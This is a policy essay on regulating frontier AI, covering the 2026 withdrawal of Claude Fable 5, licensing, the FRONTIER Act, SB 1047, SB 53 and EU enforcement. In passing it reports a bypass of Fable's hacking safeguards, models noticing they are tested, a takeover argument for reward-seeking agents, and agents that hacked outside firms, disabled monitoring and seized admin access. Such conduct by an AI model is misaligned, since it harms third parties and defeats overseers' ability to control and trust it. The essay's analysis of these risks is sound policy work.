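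Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. Someone harmed by an open-weight model inside a commercial product can therefore sue the seller. If the harm came from a stranger running the same model at home, the victim would have to find that person in order to sue.

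## Licensing: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and proposals for prior approval

A licensing rule forbids an activity until the state permits it, so it can prevent harm without relying on a victim to find a defendant. In June 2026 the US government used such a rule to withdraw a leading AI model from all its users in one evening.

### From the letter to the relaunch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

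At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

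Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and that Fable stayed blocked. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

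In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. Anthropic claims that the classifier blocks the technique that had caused the alarm more than 99 per cent of the time, but admits that more harmless programming requests are now blocked too.

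### What the government knew

The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Lutnick did not explain how. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, reports a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the weakness could give users a working cyber weapon.

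Anthropic disagreed with almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, describes a narrow weakness that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company later found that several less capable models identified the same flaws, including a Chinese open-weight model that a letter to Anthropic could not affect. If that is right, withdrawing Fable protected very little, because an attacker could have used another model.

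These are a company's tests of its own product, and the government does not appear to have published anything to check them against. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre have tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The government may have had other evidence that it cannot publish, but the public evidence for an emergency order looks weak.

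Anthropic's broader objection is that nobody can yet build a model whose safeguards never fail, so recalling models for narrow weaknesses would stop every developer from releasing anything. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but a standard that every product fails does let the regulator choose which company to stop. There was some reason to worry about that in June, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. However, on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

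### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia.

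The second ground, what Russian intelligence might do with the model, is an odd basis for a worldwide rule. It meant that a Canadian accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet also needed a licence.

It is also unclear whether anything was exported, since users of a hosted model never receive its weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

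One of the government's two possible replies is that access gradually gives away some of what the weights contain, through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat showing the computer-run version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

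The other reply is that some answers may themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The argument would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

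Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were legal. A developer that receives a similar letter will therefore have to comply before it knows whether the controls are legal.

### Speed without procedure

Anthropic complied with the letter within hours, while Google still has not fully carried out the remedies in an antitrust case that began in 2020. One reason is that a licence requirement binds as soon as the government imposes it, whereas an antitrust remedy has to wait for a trial. Another is that Anthropic controlled a hosted model, so a single decision by the company affected users even in countries where the Commerce Department has no authority.

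The government aimed the order at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too, including organisations using Mythos to defend critical infrastructure. Cutting off only foreigners would have required Anthropic to know who its users were. AI developers could check the identities of users of their most capable models, as banks must do with their customers, but the checks would have to be in place before an emergency.

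But the order did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using either model inside the company. Restricting foreigners' access would have done almost nothing to prevent a model from escaping or acting against its developer.

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications as well. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval, and that nobody had been required to review this one. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The four members asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same capability, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted. Under an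 ordinary licensing law, a company could look up most of the answers before it launched a product.

The episode will probably affect developers who never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June had directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now know that the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not take part. This threat may work even if courts would eventually reject such limits, because a developer might be unable to distribute its model freely for a year before winning its lawsuit.

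### How drug approval works

Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the launch. Under a system of prior approval, Anthropic would have needed permission before launching on 9 June. People who want such a system for AI often model it on the approval of medicines.

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never checked whether it was safe. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, it required them to show that the drugs worked as well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now reviews a new drug in roughly these steps:

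1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing on people. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
3. It gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose, then to up to several hundred patients to see whether it works. Finally, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger trial, often with 300 to 3,000 patients.
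4. It submits all the evidence, along with details of how it will manufacture the drug. The FDA's scientists usually take between six months and a year to review this, and may inspect the factory.
5. The FDA refuses the drug or approves it for a particular use, with a label listing its risks.
6. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the FDA can add warnings or have the drug withdrawn.

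Regulators eventually approve only about one in eight of the drugs that companies test on people. The burden of proof is on the company throughout, so a drug stays off the market while its safety is in doubt.

This is possible because the product is well defined, trials predict its effects on patients reasonably well, and hardly anyone takes it before the FDA has had a chance to object.

### A product that keeps changing

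A drug tablet has a fixed recipe, and a company that changes it has to tell the regulator. An AI model is harder to define as a product. Fable and Mythos were the same model with different safeguards, and when Fable returned on 1 July, it had a different classifier from the version Anthropic had switched off. Developers also connect models to new tools, and a model that can only write text is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a bank account.

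This problem seems manageable. A regulator could approve a model together with its safeguards and tools, and require a new review only for important changes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, takes a similar approach by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as publishing the weights or adding a feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Small changes that unexpectedly turn out to matter would be harder to handle.

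Approval for a particular use would be harder to copy. The FDA assesses whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for people with a certain disease. A general-purpose model has no set list of uses, so a regulator would have to weigh everything people might do with it. Even for drugs, the approved uses are not strict limits, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions.

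### Tests that may not predict harm

Even an honest and careful trial can miss rare harms. If a product causes harm with probability *p* each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect therefore cannot rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a rate of 1 in 1,000. Doctors can accept this because patients suffer side effects one at a time, and the FDA can react once reports accumulate. If a developer tests a model 30,000 times without getting a seriously dangerous answer, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers daily.

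The formula also assumes that users behave like testers, but some users are attackers who search for requests that the testers missed. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its launch. Three days after the launch, the US government had a report of a way round them. People disagree about how serious it was, but if testers missed it in one of the longest reviews any model had received, a licence based on such reviews would not guarantee much.

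A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably in a test. Suppose ten of 100 models awaiting approval are dangerous, and the test never rejects a safe one. If the test catches nine of the dangerous models, 91 models pass and one of them is dangerous. If most of the dangerous models detect the test and it catches only one, 99 pass and nine of them are dangerous. The public would then be barely safer than with no test, and probably less careful, because every model on the market would have a certificate.

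Regulators have already dealt with another product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Researchers had exposed the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The same approach could work for AI, but it would mean monitoring a model in real use, where it could do damage.

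### Agents that nobody can test safely

Some future AI systems may be impossible to test safely, and Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that governments should prepare for them. The paper focuses on long-term planning agents, which choose actions based on how well those actions serve a goal over a long period. Many would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward.

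A sufficiently capable agent that tries to maximize its reward has a reason to stop people from ever withholding it, and the surest way to do that is to take control from them. It is hard for a laboratory to test safely whether its agent would try this. A test that gives the agent a real chance of succeeding could itself cause a disaster. If the agent has no real chance, it may recognize this and behave well, so the laboratory learns little about what it would do when it could succeed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should control the resources needed to build them. This goes beyond licensing, because no test result would allow a developer to build such an agent.

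The argument is valid if such agents pursue reward above everything else and can tell when rebellion would work, but neither is certain. Developers may be able to train agents with more limited goals, or to look for signs of a plan in a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour. They can also test weaker agents, which would be worse at hiding bad intentions, though behaviour might change just as agents became able to hide them. For present models, the argument is mainly a warning not to read too much into good behaviour. It becomes much stronger as agents improve, and a government that waited for proof would have to allow the experiment that Cohen and colleagues want to avoid.

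### Harm before release

Prior approval normally controls sales, because a drug in a locked laboratory is no threat to the public. AI models can do harm before they are released. Requiring approval for release would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, because they were in an internal test. Developers also use their newest models to write code and do research long before customers get them.

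Drug law addresses this problem by requiring companies to get the FDA's agreement before they test a drug on people. An AI regulator could likewise require permission before a developer trains a very large model or runs tests in which a model tries to attack computers. The regulator would need to know that such work was planned, and work on very large models would be hard to hide because of the amount of hardware involved.

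Testing in stages, as companies do with new drugs, may also be useful. A few volunteers take the drug first, then more, so that any harm shows up while few people are exposed. The release of Mythos and GPT-5.6 to lists of trusted partners in June worked in much the same way. This is sensible protection against faults that affect the users themselves, but weaker protection against a model that could do enormous damage from a single computer.

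### Whether licences are worth having

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke their licences. The following month, Kapoor and Narayanan replied with an essay titled *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor thought licensing infeasible because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. If the cost halves annually, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $8 million in seven years, and far more people will be able to build one without a licence. One leak or one unlicensed developer is enough to put a model in circulation. They thought licensing ineffective because criminals would ignore the rules, while the cost of complying would leave the market to a few large companies. Thousands of products would then depend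 on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. They preferred to strengthen defences downstream of the model, as they did in their later essay "AI as Normal Technology".

A licence cannot keep a capability scarce for ever, as the first objection shows, but a delay of several years can help a lot if people use it to repair the software that a new model could attack. The most capable models are still so expensive that only a few companies train them, and in June the government needed to write to only one. If a careful, law-abiding company can lose control of its agents during a test, even a rule that criminals ignore covers an important part of the risk.

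Their point about concentration is stronger. Licensing can keep new competitors out, and an industry of three or four firms may capture its regulator more easily. Regulators also tend to be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug will probably face a hearing in Congress, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely learn they could have had it. Delaying AI models does similar harm, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is useful to the people who repair them.

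The best argument for licensing is that, unlike liability, it does not depend on a developer's ability to pay damages. This makes licensing most attractive for the worst harms, but tests predict those harms least well.

### Who could stop a model

In May 2026 a drug-style review of AI models was under discussion in Washington. The executive order that followed in June was much milder. The main proposals since then would let companies release models without permission but give the government the power to stop them.

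| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-style review, if it followed the FDA closely | A regulator | The developer's own test results, which the regulator checks | No release without approval |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | The developer | Government tests of models that companies choose to share | None; the scheme is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to review by a court | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, often based on reports from licensed outside verifiers | An order lasting 45 or 90 days, which can cover development and internal use |
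| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three listed sources | Suspension by court order |

This choice matters most when the evidence is weak. Drug-style approval makes a developer wait until it can show that its model is safe, while an emergency power leaves the model in use unless the government can show that it is dangerous. At present neither side could prove much about a new frontier model, so the outcome would often depend on which side had the burden of proof.

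Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and its duties increase with a company's size. The heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Obernolte's office expects only a handful to qualify.

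According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The government would license the verifiers instead of the models. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. In every order, the Secretary would have to give reasons and state what the developer must do to end it. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at any hearing.

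A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The bill defines an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A court could read this to cover any such risk that exists now, even if the disaster itself is years away. That would make the power much broader than its name suggests.

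Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer earning $30 million a day from a model could afford that if a court counted one violation a day, but wilful disobedience would also be a crime. Another weakness, which is easier to fix, is that the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, some models as dangerous as those the law covers will therefore fall below the threshold.

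If the bill had been in force in June, Lutnick would have had to give reasons and would normally have had to let Anthropic fix the problem first. If Anthropic's description of the weakness is accurate, he could hardly have found a risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The bill would bar federal officials from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter relied on a different ground, the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models, so a future Secretary might still be able to send a similar letter.

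**Anthropic's draft.** In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a bill of its own. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a threshold of deaths or damage similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

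Anthropic would be writing rules for itself four months after the government shut down its two best models, and the draft would make another such shutdown much harder. Requiring the government to go to a judge is still reasonable. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day when they have to, and a government that must explain its evidence to a court is less likely to act on a rumour or a grudge. The process would be too slow if the evidence were too technical for a judge to assess quickly, or if agents were already spreading.

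The rules on evaluators are a weaker part of the draft. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A company could still choose evaluators with a reputation for leniency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it warned the developer and recommended a suitable remedy. This gives it a reason to be strict. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

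Congress has passed neither. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and add audits of companies that use AI to build its successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of the changes listed there concerns the emergency orders.

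Two other proposals are less developed. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow down or shut off their models after a catastrophic incident. Such an order would come too late for the victims of the first incident but might prevent a second.

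In June the Commerce Department learned of the alleged weakness from another company's researchers. Emergency powers are of little use if officials don't know about the emergency, so whether a government can stop a dangerous model in time will depend heavily on what developers are required to tell it beforehand.

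## Disclosure and audit: legislating before the harm, from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

A disclosure duty makes a company reveal its risks before anyone is harmed, and an audit checks whether what it revealed is true. Neither requires an estimate of how much damage AI will do, so lawmakers should be able to use both while the worst harms are still hypothetical. But in 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed such duties, partly for lack of evidence.

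### The 2024 veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Its two main parts, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would have required developers to submit plans for testing their models and reducing the risk of "critical harms" (mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage), and to take reasonable care to avoid those harms. The state's attorney general could have sued developers for damages if they did not take that care. The bill also called for yearly outside audits from 2026 and a way to shut a model down completely.

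State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had already softened the bill on the industry's advice, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. Bustamante records that the final version passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and pointed to other bills he had signed on "specific known risks" such as deepfakes, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Yet in the same message he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. These positions are hard to reconcile because evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened can only come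 from tests and smaller accidents, and few serious accidents had occurred by 2024.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's target. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks. His argument is good for software that screens job applicants, which is only as dangerous as the decisions people leave to it, but weak for a general-purpose model, which can both answer homework questions and attack a computer.

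Wiener replied that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". Newsom vetoed the bill partly because harm had not been proven, but he did not claim that the danger was imaginary.

### Which of the harms have happened

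Two years later, some of the harms that SB 1047's supporters warned about have occurred, on a small scale.

| Harm | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| AI agents attack other organisations' computers without instructions to do so | Yes: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models into three outside organisations |
| Agents interfere with the monitoring meant to control them | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
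| Agents take over important parts of their developer's systems | California alleges this about OpenAI; no court has ruled |
| An AI system runs where nobody can switch it off | No publicly known case |
| An AI model causes, or helps someone cause, mass casualties | No publicly known case |
| One AI incident does more than $500 million of damage | No publicly known case |

The second row comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The third row comes from an IBTimes UK report of an allegation that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

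Nobody can now reasonably dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but no incident has come close to the scale of harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that agents will sometimes attack a stranger's computers in pursuit of a goal, but much weaker evidence that they could bring down a power grid.

Past fears about biological weapons are a reason not to assume that every feared harm will arrive. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) recall the alarm in 2010 that amateurs would soon use synthetic biology to make new diseases. The alarm largely faded when most of the amateurs turned out to be learning the basics. The paper also checked a widely reported study of chatbots and pandemics against Wikipedia, and found that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers as the chatbots. It suggests that controlling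 laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more good than controlling language models. The chatbots dated from 2023, so the comparison is little guide to what current models can add, but the case for watching suppliers does not depend on it.

### What the new laws require

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto (Morrison Foerster (2025)). It kept the idea of a published safety plan but dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill (Winshell (2025)). An earlier draft required audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2030 date was meant to give an auditing industry time to grow.

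New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib 2025) describes that version as covering developers that spent at least $100 million on training, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, New York replaced the spending test with a revenue test and cut the penalties to about California's level.

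| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Safety plan, reasonable care, yearly audit, ability to shut down | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations, plus damages | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
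| RAISE Act, New York | As in SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations | Document the model and summarise its training data; for the most advanced, assess and reduce large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

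Illinois's SB 315, signed in mid-2026, requires the audits that California dropped. Independent auditors will check companies' compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

SB 53 also requires smaller developers of frontier models to publish a basic report on each model, including its intended uses and the restrictions on them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts these public reports with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. Publication lets journalists and watchdogs look for broken promises, but it also gives companies a reason to leave out embarrassing information that a regulator could ask for privately.

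The state laws' penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. The smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, and one with revenue of $20 billion a year does so in under half an hour. The European maximum rises with turnover, so a developer with worldwide turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion.

Salib thinks critics expect too much of such laws. Their complaints about vague terms, overworked officials and unsuitable fines could apply to almost any statute, and rejecting a decent bill usually leads to a worse one or none. The state laws also let developers choose their own precautions, which is sensible when nobody knows which work best. He doubted in 2025 that Congress would soon offer anything better, and it still has not passed a law on catastrophic AI risk. President Trump has meanwhile issued an executive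 order aimed at blocking the states' AI safety laws (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. Developers must report a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. The law's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Because legislators defined the danger by its worst outcome, the law did not require developers to report the kind of accident that might warn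 of that outcome.

Some of this is easy to fix. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can make them.

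The first public dispute over SB 53 is about whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework. The law lets developers decide what their frameworks promise, but fines them for breaking those promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would rate each new model from one to three on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released three models, including its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, without publishing the ratings (Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, relaying Fortune). OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under an older internal system, which the Midas Project says has no separate category for loss of control.

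If the Midas Project is right about all three, OpenAI could owe $3 million. The larger problem is that penalties for broken promises give developers an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, since a promise to "consider relevant risks" is much harder to break than a promise of detailed ratings. Developers will probably do so unless the law sets a minimum for what the frameworks must contain.

California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relied on older laws. His office had subpoenaed the company in late September as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His office still complains that OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered, so nobody outside the company knows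 how large the problem is (Los Angeles Times).

The European Commission's AI Office started with more power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

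The European Commission sent its first formal questions to developers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail: how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It does not appear to have used these powers to fine anyone or withdraw a model.

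The Commission could ask these questions within weeks because it already had the legal power. It had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years earlier. Much of the law's delay comes from creating such powers, so it matters a great deal whether legislators start before the first accident.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 1047 identified dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, which improved on earlier models mainly by using more computation to work through each question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

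They expect the threshold to become harder to apply as well as less accurate. Developers train models on text that other models have written, and a court would have to decide whether the computation that produced the text counts. It would also have to decide whether to count work that is repeated when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to build an equally capable model below it, the second model may escape the law entirely. Companies can use these ambiguities to stay under the threshold.

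Their alternative is to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. This would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. It would also let a regulator look beyond the properties of individual models, for example at whether an employee could sabotage a safety system or how the company uses models it has not released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running partly on an unreleased model.

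In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds that developers update their models almost weekly and may eventually build ones that never stop learning. A law that applies to "the model" would then have to specify which version it covers, whereas the company would remain the same legal person.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover developers based on the computation they use, and assign the heaviest duties based on revenue. A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but revenue is a worse measure of danger than spending. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train a model as capable as anyone's and still escape the main duties of both laws. Any test based on a firm's size also misses a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model, as well as everyone who downloads an open-weight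 one.

For hosted models, regulating the company is clearly better. States already know how to find a large firm and make it answer questions, and legislators do not have to predict how the next model will work.

### Who checks what developers disclose

Guha and colleagues doubt that disclosure, registration and auditing will work as well as their supporters expect. A disclosure law may demand information that no developer can collect, and agencies may lack the expertise to verify what they receive. Registration rules may cover the wrong models, because nobody knows which features make a model dangerous, and developers may evade them. They think auditing can be effective, but it is expensive and needs independent auditors who can agree on what to measure.

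The first of these doubts already applies in Europe. According to Uuk, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission has begun to set up its own secure test environments.

California is trying to create a profession of independent AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 will make it illegal from 2029 for unregistered auditors to check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. SB 813 sets up a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". Auditors may not assess their own earlier work and must keep their records for ten years. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could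 not expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). OpenAI supported both bills, but a software trade association warned that they would give California its own auditing rules before national standards existed (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

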